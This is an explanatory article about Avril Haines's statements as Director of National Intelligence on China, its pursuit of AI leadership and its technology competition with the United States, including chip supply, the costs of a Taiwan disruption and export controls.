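# Avril Haines on China's AI ambitions and technology competition with the United States

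## Haines's role and how she defined the competition with China

Avril Haines is an American lawyer and national security official who served as Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from January 2021 to January 2025. The DNI leads the US intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. In that post, Haines gave Congress and the public the agencies' view of China, including its pursuit of leadership in artificial intelligence (AI).

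Haines had earlier worked in both intelligence and policy. She was deputy director of the CIA, which supplies the president with analysis, from August 2013 to January 2015. She then served until January 2017 as deputy national security adviser in Barack Obama's White House, on the staff that helps decide how to act on that analysis. So when senators later asked her about the Obama administration's approach to China, they were asking partly about her own work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, named her its eleventh president in June 2026, and she started on 28 September.

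Between her two periods in government, Haines consulted for WestExec Advisors, a Washington firm. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021), she described one project there, a report sponsored by a client, the Open Philanthropy Project, on how the Defense Department should adapt its testing of AI, particularly deep learning systems. At her confirmation hearing on 19 January 2021, transcribed in the committee's *Open Hearing* (2023), Senator John Cornyn pointed out that WestExec's website had once advertised help for American universities seeking Chinese donations without endangering their Pentagon research grants. Haines answered that she had not known of the advertisement, had done no consulting on China, and had worked for the firm less than a day a month on average.

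### The DNI and the Annual Threat Assessment

Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the hearing, Senator Mark Warner listed the three missions Congress gave the office: to advise the president on intelligence, to lead the intelligence community, and to run the National Intelligence Program. The community consists of 18 organisations, including the DNI's own office, and nine of them are in the Defense Department. In *A Conversation With Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations event in December 2024, Haines said that each agency tends to serve its nearest client and that somebody has to direct them all toward national priorities. Her office also received probably well over a thousand requests a year for coordinated answers from the White House and other policy bodies. Part of its work was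 to show them where the agencies disagreed.

Senator Marco Rubio, who chaired the hearing, reminded Haines that the DNI does not make policy. Senator Angus King worried that her long relationship with Joe Biden might unconsciously skew her advice. She replied that a president should have a quite different relationship with a DNI than with a national security adviser, and that she meant to keep "at arm's length". Her promise did not bind later directors. O'Neill (2026), in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, argued from his experience as a CIA official that Bill Pulte's appointment as acting DNI pointed to a more political function for the office.

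The agencies' main public document is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires and the DNI releases in coordination with the heads of the other agencies. According to Haines's office, the ODNI (2021), the report is unclassified, focuses on the most direct and serious threats of the next year, and goes to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses. Readers outside government therefore see the agencies' judgements without most of the secret material behind them. Haines told senators in 2023 that the agencies had relied on Section 702 in preparing that year's report. Section 702 is a legal power to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American service providers.

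A public hearing normally accompanies the report. CBS News reported that in April 2021 Haines testified beside the directors of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI. It was the first such hearing since 2019. Defense One's *Intelligence Community’s Biggest Challenge Is Restoring ‘Trust and Confidence’* (2021) reported that the Trump administration had dropped the practice after Dan Coats, then the DNI, and other intelligence chiefs publicly contradicted its talking points. At Rubio's request, Haines committed to testifying every year.

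In these documents, terms such as "we assess" and "probably" mark judgements, and a news report that drops them presents an estimate as a finding. In *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*, delivered in March 2023, Haines (2023) reported as fact that Xi Jinping had secured a third five-year term as China's leader. She put "we assess" before the claim that Xi and his colleagues would try to press Taiwan on unification and divide Washington from its allies. An assessment is a judgement that analysts reach from incomplete evidence. It can be wrong, and it does not recommend any action. "Probably" marks an inference the analysts lean towards, such as Haines's statement that a speech Xi had given that week "probably" reflected growing pessimism in Beijing about relations with the United States. "Almost certainly" is stronger, and Haines used it for the view that Vladimir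 Putin had not foreseen how far his invasion of Ukraine would strengthen America's alliances.

### Four kinds of statement

Much of what people attribute to Haines is the intelligence agencies' collective view, though some of it is hers alone. The written Annual Threat Assessment is the best evidence of what the agencies jointly believed, because their leaders coordinated it before release, but it is weaker evidence of what Haines personally thought.

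Her prepared opening statements stay close to that text. KPBS's *Intelligence Chiefs Say China, Russia Are Biggest Threats To U.S* (2021) noted that her remarks in April 2021 echoed the report released the day before, and the central phrase, that China was increasingly "a near-peer competitor", appears in both. Haines chose to begin that statement with Beijing, explaining that China was the agencies' unparalleled priority.

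Nobody coordinates answers to senators' questions in advance, and the wording is loose, with frequent use of "in a sense" and "in effect". The answers are good evidence of how Haines reasoned, but they don't reliably establish a settled agency position unless the written report makes the same point.

Haines's statements as a nominee carry the least weight as intelligence, because on 19 January 2021 she held no office and told Rubio that she had not yet had an in-depth classified briefing on Chinese counterintelligence matters. Her answers that day show her outlook and her promises but add little to what was already known about China. Her manner changed once she was in office, as her written answers of February 2021 show. When Rubio asked for her message to countries that would not ban Chinese suppliers from their 5G telephone networks, she replied with an estimate of the security risks, qualified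 with "probably". When asked whether she would advocate funding for American alternatives, she wrote that choosing the response was up to policymakers.

Haines gave her fullest account of how far policymakers shaped what she said in public when she discussed Russia at the Council on Foreign Relations. Her host, Michael Froman, asked whether releasing intelligence to build support for a policy might politicise the agencies, and she did not dismiss the worry. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Biden had sent officials to warn allies, many of whom suspected Washington of exaggerating. Haines said that she took her talking points from the analysts and never cleared them with the policy community. She brought a senior military analyst to NATO to answer questions directly, and she briefed separately from the secretaries of state and defence so that the allies could tell intelligence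 from policy.

This is Haines's own account of one set of briefings about another country, so it does not prove that everything she said about China came directly from analysts. But it is consistent with the rest of the record. For example, her opening remarks overlapped with the written reports, and once in office she refused to say which policy she preferred.

### Adversary or competitor

The agencies use "strategic competition" to mean the long contest between the United States and rival major powers over influence, technology, military strength and international rules. Haines told senators in 2023 that the contest with China and Russia was over how the world would evolve and whether anyone could check the rise of authoritarian government. At the CFR event, she said that China and Russia pose a far greater counterintelligence threat than terrorist groups do, so spying on a major power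 requires the agencies to make long-term investments in collection systems that a sophisticated opponent cannot easily find. She added that the two rivals could strengthen each other, since Russia had come to depend on China during the war in Ukraine and might give it technology that would let it jump ahead in some areas.

The sharpest question about China at Haines's confirmation hearing was whether a strategic competitor is also an adversary. Rubio, a Republican, and Warner, a Democrat, both opened by rejecting the old consensus that China would behave more as Washington hoped as it grew richer. Warner admitted that he had shared that view, then asked Haines "straight up" whether China under the Communist Party was an adversary of the United States.

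Haines did not give him a yes or no answer. She said China was "adversarial on some issues", while on others, such as climate change, the United States tried to cooperate with it. She never called China a partner. She said Biden's overall frame for China was that of a "global competitor". But in espionage and the other matters that a DNI handles, she said, China was an adversary, and the agencies had to counter its illegal, unfair and aggressive actions. Defense One summarized her position as treating China as a competitor to the country and an adversary to the DNI.

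The distinction is coherent, since two governments can spy on each other and still negotiate over emissions. But "competitor" was the incoming president's word, not a finding by analysts. An intelligence chief works mostly on the hostile part of the relationship, and a report on threats will contain little about cooperation, so the threat assessments don't show how much cooperation there is.

Senator Susan Collins, who regarded China as clearly a "geopolitical adversary", asked whether Haines had any concerns about how the Obama administration had handled it. Haines said that policy had to evolve to meet a "particularly assertive and aggressive China". She added, "I do support an aggressive stance, in a sense, to deal with the challenge", and said this was more assertive than the Obama administration's position had been. Haines was then a nominee, and these remarks were about as close as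 she came in the hearing to giving a policy view of her own on China. She said the agencies would contribute by understanding China's intentions and capabilities and identifying the actions that ran against American interests.

Senator Ben Sasse was more interested in the budget than in the label. He complained that leaders had promised a pivot to Asia every year, but that neither hiring nor senior briefings reflected it. Haines had said she would make China a priority, and Sasse wanted it to be the top priority. He asked for a plan by 30 June to recruit more Mandarin speakers and to assign more officers and analysts to China than to counterterrorism, which he considered the lesser problem.

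Haines largely conceded, explaining that most senior intelligence officials had spent their careers on counterterrorism, war zones and the Middle East, and that the community had less experience with Asia. She promised to come back within six months of her confirmation, asked to work with Sasse on how to measure progress, and accepted his point about the articles. The Senate confirmed her the next day, 84 to 10.

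By April, she was calling China "an unparalleled priority" (Haines 2021, *DNI's Final ATA Oral Remarks to SSCI*). She still said "an" rather than "the", but "unparalleled" gave Sasse what he had asked for, at least in words. Outsiders cannot see the agencies' use of resources as easily, but *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of the 2021 report and hearings, found the agencies moving from counterterrorism towards near-peer rivals, "perhaps too slowly".

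### An unparalleled priority that wanted calm

In March 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Haines still described China as an "absolutely unparalleled" long-term priority, according to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence views China as 'unparalleled' long-term priority*. A year later, she repeated the phrase and also called the Chinese Communist Party the "leading and most consequential threat" to US national security and leadership.

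Yet in the same March 2023 statement, Haines said "we assess that Beijing still believes it benefits most" from keeping tensions from spiralling and relations with Washington stable. Relations were poor at the time. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and two days before the hearing Xi had accused Washington of suppressing China, in the most direct public criticism the agencies had seen from him. Haines said Beijing wanted a quiet East Asia, feared more economic punishment from the United States and its partners, and thought a steady relationship with Washington would spare it setbacks elsewhere. Most importantly, Xi needed time to deal with problems at home. The agencies expected China's long-term growth to keep slowing because of debt, unfavourable demographics, inequality, too much investment and too little consumption.

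These judgements are compatible. Calling China the top priority is a decision about where the agencies should focus their effort, based on China's capabilities and long-term ambitions. The judgement about stability concerns how Beijing preferred to manage its relationship with the United States in the near term. A rival may want stability because it allows time to grow stronger, and Haines described Xi's motive in roughly those terms.

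Haines's judgement that Beijing wanted calm is hard to reconcile with another part of the same statement. She said that in the short term the party was taking an "increasingly aggressive approach to external affairs", and she listed a growing nuclear arsenal, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations and the coercion of foreign companies. A government that wanted calm above everything else would presumably do less of this. The most likely explanation is that Beijing expected to continue all of it without setting off the crisis or the sanctions it feared, though a single accident could prove that expectation wrong. Outsiders can hardly check the judgement, because it concerns what a small group of leaders believed, and Haines offered their probable motives without the intelligence behind them. A wish for calm also did not imply a pause in the competition over technology. Haines said the party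 was still forcing foreign companies to hand over technology and intellectual property to build up China's own capabilities.

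## China's pursuit of AI leadership

Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, gave senators an argument about why China's leader wants AI and what he is doing to get it. She began with Xi's ambitions, then turned to China's weak economy, and then to theft and trade retaliation. The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of a statement that also covers Ukraine, Gaza and fentanyl, and she did not have time to explain some of its steps fully.

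### The argument of March 2024

Xi sees China as a leading world power. According to Haines, Chinese leaders believe they must project power around the world to resist American pressure, because they are convinced that the United States will not tolerate a powerful China. They still want good relations with Washington because they think stability helps attract foreign investment.

That ambition depended on a troubled economy. Haines cited youth unemployment of around 14.9 per cent, massive local debts, a shrinking property market and an ageing, falling population. Beijing had no major consumer stimulus on the way. Xi was counting instead on investment in advanced manufacturing and robotics, AI, and high-performance computing to "drive productivity gains and spur future growth". Haines did not explain why productivity mattered so much, but the falling population may be one reason, since a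 country with fewer workers has to produce more per worker to keep growing.

Xi was relying on technology, and Haines said he was also "increasingly concerned" that the United States could interfere with China's technological goals. By then, Washington was restricting exports of advanced chips. In March 2023, Haines had already told the same committee that a speech by Xi probably reflected growing anxiety about China's home-grown technology, and that he now blamed the United States for the difficulties.

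Haines then said that China was pursuing technological self-reliance, acquiring or stealing technology from others, using coercion to control important supply chains, and retaliating against American firms. She put "consequently" only before the retaliation and introduced the drive for self-reliance with "furthermore", so her wording doesn't quite support reading all of these actions as a reaction to American pressure. A year earlier, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) had judged that Beijing was "doubling down" on efforts to innovate at home and become self-sufficient, partly because its leaders thought state direction would modernise the military and sustain growth. Without American restrictions, China would probably still want its own AI industry, though perhaps less urgently.

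Some steps in the argument are easier to verify than others. The public can check the state of the property market but not what Xi believes about American intentions. Haines attached "likely" and "probably" to forecasts, but she stated what Chinese leaders believed and what Xi was counting on without any "we assess". Those claims may well rest on good intelligence, but the public has no way of telling.

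Haines cautioned that Xi's "emphasis on control and central oversight" was unlikely to solve corruption, demographic decline or the economy's structural problems. In its February assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) gave examples of how control could make things worse. Beijing had passed data security and espionage laws that targeted foreign firms, and had cracked down on China's own technology companies. Such heavy-handed policies were largely responsible for a collapse in consumer and investor confidence, even though the leadership was relying on technology companies to revive growth.

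The same analysts, however, thought a slowdown was unlikely to curtail spending on state priorities, noting that one large state-owned enterprise had signalled at least $13.7 billion for emerging industries, including AI. In 2023 the U.S. Intelligence Community had expected a slowing economy to force some "guns versus butter" choices in technology and industrial policy, but mostly at the margins, because an economy of China's size can still fund almost any single priority. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), published two months after Haines left office, was consistent with this view. It described a boom in Chinese generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) while still expecting China's growth to keep slowing.

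### Theft, purchase and retaliation

Haines said China was trying to "acquire, steal, or compel the production of" other countries' intellectual property and capabilities. These methods differ widely, and some may be legal. A Chinese company may be acting legally when it buys a foreign start-up or hires its engineers, but not when it hacks the start-up. Beijing uses compulsion when it requires foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to Chinese customers. The U.S. Intelligence Community listed investments, talent recruitment and academic collaboration alongside cyber operations and illicit procurement. Grouping them is reasonable in a report on threats because all of them can transfer knowledge to China, but it makes it hard to tell from the list how much of China's progress came from crime.

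The available numbers don't settle the question either. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that China had taken hundreds of gigabytes of proprietary material from Asian, European and North American companies, and that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. Neither figure separates AI from other technology. The volume of data taken doesn't measure its value, and the espionage figure was already four years old and depends partly on where investigators looked.

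Congress took up AI espionage again on 25 June 2026, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported testimony that the United States had been asleep for decades while China took its ideas and, more recently, its advances in AI, with the Chinese military first in line to benefit. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a campaign that combines cyber espionage, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. He called it "instrumental" in China's rapid economic and military rise.

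John Yang, who leads the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the committee for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". He and other critics agreed that the United States must check Beijing's efforts to acquire foreign secrets. They objected to measures broad enough to affect students, property owners and researchers of Chinese descent, as well as private Chinese companies. They thought such measures would weaken American security, presumably in part because talented people would take their skills elsewhere.

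Shedd was talking mainly about the size of the threat and Yang about the remedy, so both could be right, but their views conflict on academic collaboration. Targeted restrictions are hard to apply if, as Shedd says, spying and ordinary research are mixed together. Yang's position implies that most collaboration is harmless, in which case a broad ban would punish many people to stop a few. Shedd's claim that theft was instrumental to China's rise is also stronger than anything Haines said in 2024. She cited both theft and home-grown innovation and did not say which had contributed more.

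Russia is another possible source of technology. In March 2024 Haines said that Moscow's need for help in Ukraine had forced it to grant "some long-sought concessions" to China, North Korea and Iran. She went a little further at the CFR event that December, saying that Russia was now more beholden to China and might give it things that could make China "sort of leapfrog in certain technology areas".

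Haines did not name the areas, and AI is an unlikely candidate. Help with hypersonic missiles or undersea capabilities seems more plausible, since Gabbard, who led the agencies after Haines, credited Russia with both in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). Haines also said only that Russia was "potentially" willing to offer more and that this "could" help China jump ahead. She was describing an incentive created by the war, and she gave no example of a transfer that had already changed China's position.

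According to Haines, Chinese leaders had changed their approach to retaliation over the previous year and were now imposing "at least some tangible costs" on American firms, while holding back enough to avoid harm at home. The 2023 written assessment helps explain this restraint. China dominates the mining and processing of several strategic minerals and could cut off buyers, but the U.S. Intelligence Community expected such restrictions to speed up the search for other suppliers.

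In December 2024, in the last weeks of Haines's term, Beijing responded to new American export controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. By March 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China was building a formal system for trade retaliation under tighter central control. Its methods included administrative rules, logistics delays and supposedly technical barriers against chosen firms or sectors, along with messages to deter others. Analysts also thought Beijing was looking for ways to prevent a major escalation. This still broadly fit Haines's description of limited retaliation, although China was now going further than before.

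### How central AI was

AI was a minor part of what Haines said about China until 2024. In her 2021 testimony, she called China a "near-peer competitor," referring to its power in general. In her March 2023 statement, she used the term AI once, near the end, as one of two "indirect threats" not tied to any particular country. Her long passage on China did not mention AI, even where she discussed forced technology transfer.

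The U.S. Intelligence Community's written assessment that year also said little about AI. Its chapter on China covered chips, minerals, batteries, medicines and solar panels under technology and economics, but not AI. The chapter's only mention of AI was under influence operations, where analysts noted that China was rapidly improving its AI and big data analytics and might use them beyond its borders.

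A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community listed AI as one of five fields that Beijing was prioritising, along with advanced power and energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. It also mentioned AI in its passages on military research, influence and intelligence work. Haines's March 2024 statement also placed AI within Xi's plan for growth.

The timing of ChatGPT's release may explain the change in the reports. OpenAI released the chatbot, which brought generative AI to a mass public, in November 2022, only about seven weeks before analysts stopped adding information to the 2023 report on 18 January. China was interested in AI before then, so the change in the reports at least partly reflects a change in what American analysts thought worth including.

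In 2024 Haines told senators that the Chinese government wanted AI for growth and feared losing access to it. Even then, she listed AI alongside robotics and high-performance computing without singling it out, and she did not say that China meant to lead the world in it.

#### Norms that lag behind

In her one reference to AI in 2023, Haines said that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms for their use, protect privacy or prevent dangerous outcomes. She expected different technologies to combine in ways that would make breakthroughs harder to predict.

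The judgement reappeared in the written report of 2024. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, quoted the agencies as writing that AI and biotechnology were spreading "at a rate that makes it challenging" to shape norms. The earlier wording, that rule-makers were falling behind, was slightly more pessimistic, but the difference may only reflect that one was a speech and the other a coordinated text. Both versions are hard to test because there is no agreed measure of how fast norms develop.

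Haines presented this as a danger common to all countries, but it also bears on China, because a government that proposes rules where none exist has an advantage. In the same statement she said the Communist Party would try to reshape global governance around standards that support its monopoly of power. By early 2024 Beijing had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which the U.S. Intelligence Community saw as an effort to win international support for Beijing's vision.

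#### The assessments after Haines

In March 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used much stronger language, judging that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". "Almost certainly" refers to the existence of the strategy, not to China's chances of success. The China chapter of the previous year's report had treated AI as a priority but included no such goal or date. Analysts now also wrote that the Chinese government was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and other priority fields, in addition to private investment.

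In March 2026 Gabbard called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. She said this while discussing AI as a global risk, and her later passage on China mentioned only technological power in general. Two years earlier, Haines had mentioned AI while describing China. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in the 2026 written assessment than in those of 2024 or 2025. It quoted a line about China "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad with its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the assessment also included China's aim of displacing the United States by 2030.

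In the text of her statement, Gabbard attributed an August 2025 extortion campaign that used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and religious institutions only to "cyber actors" and named no country. Defense One incorrectly reported that she had blamed China.

Haines made the relevant judgements while she was in office, and they do not necessarily reflect her view of Chinese AI in 2026.

### One race or several

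In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), two specialists rejected the idea that the countries are in a race. American officials often use the word, and a goal of displacing the United States by a fixed date sounds like one, but Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Washington think tank, said that the idea "flattens everything". American laboratories are preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do any cognitive task a person can. In Chan's view, Chinese policymakers take AI just as seriously but want it in factories, hospitals, schools, drug research and government offices. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given earlier to the House Select Committee in April, also said that AGI was not their goal.

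Chinese developers also compete on things other than how powerful their models are, such as cost. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes this, in its summary, to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which others can download and run on their own machines. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who appeared with Chan, said American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about using Chinese open models but would do so anyway, because the models cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones and the work did not require anything better.

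Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China because they profited from it. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both urged more spending to counter China, won lucrative government contracts. These financial interests do not show that the companies' claims are false, but they are a good reason to check them, including a statement to Congress by Scale AI's Alexandr Wang that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

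AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes testimony to Congress by Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Alperovitch argued that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century as well, because AI will transform every industry, battlefield and government. If he is right, it hardly matters that Beijing talks more about factories than about AGI, because the country with the best models would also have better factories.

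Edelman conceded part of this. He told Brookings that a political and economic imperative in China does revolve around a race, and that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic" there, while people in the United States more often use it to justify policies they already want. The specialists who dislike the word "race" therefore accept that the two governments are competing but deny that there is a single finishing line. The intelligence agencies' wording is closer to Chan's view on this than to Alperovitch's. In 2025 they wrote of the most "influential" AI power, and a country could become that by selling cheap, good-enough systems to most of the world. Their 2026 line about adoption at scale also fits Chan's view, as does Haines's 2024 argument that Xi wanted AI for productivity. The weak point in Chan's position is that Beijing's aims could change if AGI began to look close, and a lead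 in the most advanced models would then matter a great deal.

China is slightly behind on those models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, whose testimony AEI also quotes, put the usual estimate at about seven months. Edelman said in June 2026 that the gap was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asked. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they still trail the leading American systems by some months. Edelman thought it mattered more which country could spread AI through its whole economy, but that is harder to measure than a model's performance.

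## Chips, export controls and the cost of a Taiwan shutdown

AI developers need advanced chips because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model, and companies spread this work over thousands of chips. Running the finished model for customers takes additional chips. A chip calculates with transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. According to SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technology competition, a leading-edge chip holds tens of billions of them in a space the size of a quarter. Smaller transistors use less electricity per calculation, and manufacturers can fit more of them onto each chip. A developer limited to older chips can still train a large model, but will need more chips, more power and probably more time.

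Engineers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer generations. People draw the line between advanced and mature chips in different places. Fortune (2024) reported that American export rules treat anything older than the 16-to-14-nanometre generation as mature, while economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) used 28 nanometres and above. Mature chips go into appliances, cars and much military equipment, where low cost and reliability usually matter more than speed. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* calls them "foundational" because "mature" wrongly suggests they are unimportant.

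Many companies that design advanced chips do not make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to order. Fortune (2022) put TSMC's share of the made-to-order market at more than half. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, which a manufacturer can spread across many customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) describes how chipmakers across East Asia also relied on state support to become competitive. By 2023, the United States depended mainly on Taiwan for its leading-edge logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data.

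### The estimate of 4 May 2023

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 4 May 2023, Senator Rick Scott asked Haines what would happen to the American economy if China invaded Taiwan and the United States came to the island's aid (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats*, 2023). Haines said she could not be precise because so much would depend on the scenario, and mentioned that think tanks and others had studied the question. She said that if an invasion blocked TSMC's production, the cost to the "global financial economy" would be "somewhere between $600 billion to over $1 trillion" a year for the first several years, which she called "the general estimate".

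Scott had asked about a war, but Haines's figure covered only the loss of one company's chips. She did not say who had produced the estimate or how. She had just referred to outside studies, so she may have been repeating someone else's number. The agencies' written assessment that year had no such figure in its passages on China, which are reproduced in *ODNI’s “Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community”* (Erickson, 2023). Analysts wrote only that Chinese control of Taiwan "probably would have wide-ranging effects", including disruption to chip supplies. Haines gave her range in an unscripted answer, and it is best read as a rough guide to scale.

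Haines also told Scott that losing TSMC's chips would hurt China's GDP more than America's. This is plausible, since Chinese factories assemble so many of the devices that contain the chips. The potential loss gives Beijing an economic reason to keep TSMC running, though she did not claim this would be enough to prevent an invasion.

#### What the 90 per cent refers to

The Taipei Times article *Invasion could cost world economy US$1tn* reported Haines as saying that devices in 90 per cent of "almost every category" use TSMC's chips. This wording is confusing because it merges two points that she makes separately in the transcript. She says that over 90 per cent of advanced chips come from Taiwan, and that those chips are in almost every category of electronic device.

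A year later, Data Center Dynamics' *Hypothetical seizure of TSMC by China would be absolutely devastating* reported that Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, had told the House Appropriations Committee that the United States buys 92 per cent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan. This sounds the same as Haines's figure, but Haines was describing the whole world's supply from the island, not one country's purchases from one company.

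Federal Reserve economists found much less concentration when they counted manufacturing capacity. In the third quarter of 2023, Taiwan had about 52 per cent of the world's capacity for chips of 5 nanometres and below, followed by South Korea with 18 per cent and the United States with 15. Haines may still be right, because she never defined "advanced", and capacity is different from what factories make and sell. But it would be wrong to conclude from her figure that hardly any leading-edge factories exist outside Taiwan.

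#### The estimate as a share of world output

Haines estimated that a halt at TSMC would cost the world economy between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year. That is about 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of world output in 2023, or slightly more, based on the World Bank's figure of roughly $106 trillion. The world economy normally grows by around 3 per cent a year, so the loss would equal between a fifth and a third of a year's growth. Three years of losses at that rate would total $1.8 trillion to $3 trillion.

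A loss of under 1 per cent would fall very unevenly. Companies that depend on TSMC for their most advanced chips, including Nvidia and its AI customers, would have few alternative suppliers. Asia Financial's *China Capture of TSMC Would Be Devastating for US* cites a 2023 US government paper estimating that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise American prices for logic chips by as much as 59 per cent.

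Haines expected the damage to continue until others could "make up the difference", and new factories take years to build. In 2022, Congress approved $52.7 billion for chip research and manufacturing, but Asia Financial reported that the Commerce Department did not expect TSMC to start making its 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until 2028.

The estimate also leaves out most of what a war would do, including the destruction of cities and ports, a blockade of Taiwan's other trade, sanctions between China and the West, and a financial panic. At Raimondo's hearing, Congressman Jake Ellzey pointed out that around a third of the world's commerce passes through the South China Sea. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or roughly 10 per cent of world output, and that a blockade without an invasion would cost about 5 per cent.

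Bloomberg's estimate of the cost of a war is about ten times the top of Haines's range. The two are compatible because Haines estimated the cost of losing TSMC's chips, while Bloomberg estimated that of a whole conflict, using its own assumptions about who would fight and for how long. Her figure is probably far too low as an answer to the question Scott asked.

### China's own chipmaking

In 2023 the agencies wrote that China was leading the world in building new chip factories. It had 11 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity in 2019, and the agencies cited a forecast that this would rise to 18 per cent in 2025. They expected most of the new factories to make mature chips. Western export controls were making advanced production difficult, so China was concentrating on cheaper "commodity" chips. The agencies thought it could become "a powerhouse in that segment", which could make some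 foreign buyers more reliant on it.

The forecast may have been too cautious, since Silverado projected that China would already have 27 per cent of world capacity in 2024. The two figures may be based on different counting methods, but a gap of nine percentage points is large for something analysts can partly measure by counting factories.

A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community reported that China was making progress with 7-nanometre chips for mobile phones and cryptocurrency mining. Analysts doubted that it could make high-quality cutting-edge chips in high volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Manufacturers can make 7-nanometre chips with older equipment by printing a layer in several passes, but each pass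 adds cost and another chance of error. A company can therefore make such chips for phones and still struggle to produce the huge numbers that AI data centres need.

The same assessment projected that China would make 40 per cent of all 28-nanometre chips by 2025. Other estimates, which cover all mature chips, are somewhat lower. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* puts China's share of world production at about 31 per cent at the end of 2023, and cites a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce that China will have 39 per cent of capacity by 2027. Federal Reserve economists found that China had 30 per cent of mature-chip capacity in 2023 and none of the capacity at 5 nanometres and below.

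Export controls only partly explain China's turn towards older chips, which the agencies attributed to them. China's expansion began long before Washington introduced its broad controls in October 2022. Rhodium's figure for 2015 was 17 per cent. The American industry's trade association, SIA (2025), calculated that world capacity for mature chips grew from 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023, and that more than half of that growth was in China. Chinese companies were already moving into the part of the market that was easiest to enter, and the controls gave them another reason to stay there.

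### What Haines said about export controls

In her opening statements of 2023, Haines described how Chinese leaders saw American restrictions but did not say whether the restrictions were working. She told the Armed Services Committee that Beijing wanted to avoid triggering more of them while it narrowed the technological gap. Xi, she said, "remains confident" that China can reach the technological frontier "regardless of U.S. and allied restrictions". The highest long-term priority for China's leaders was innovation at home.

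The concern about American interference that Haines attributed to Xi in March 2024 may reflect a real change, since Washington had tightened export controls after her earlier statement calling him confident. But that earlier statement also mentioned his "growing worries" about Chinese innovation. Together, the two descriptions suggest roughly that Xi believed China would succeed eventually but worried about the delay.

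Haines was willing to judge the effect of controls on Russia, telling senators in March 2023 that export controls and sanctions were hampering its war effort, particularly by limiting its access to foreign parts for weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). That effect is much easier to measure than a slowdown in Chinese chipmaking, because a country at war has to replace the weapons it uses, while nobody knows how fast Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without controls.

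At the same hearing, Senator Cornyn asked Haines whether she supported new rules to make American investment in China more transparent. She said, "without prejudice to the policy question," that more transparency would give the agencies useful information.

### Do the controls work?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that access to advanced chips was America's "biggest advantage" over China in AI. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) quotes her as calling export controls on chips "a huge success", then immediately softening this to "the signs of being a huge success". She admitted that officials had applied and enforced the controls imperfectly.

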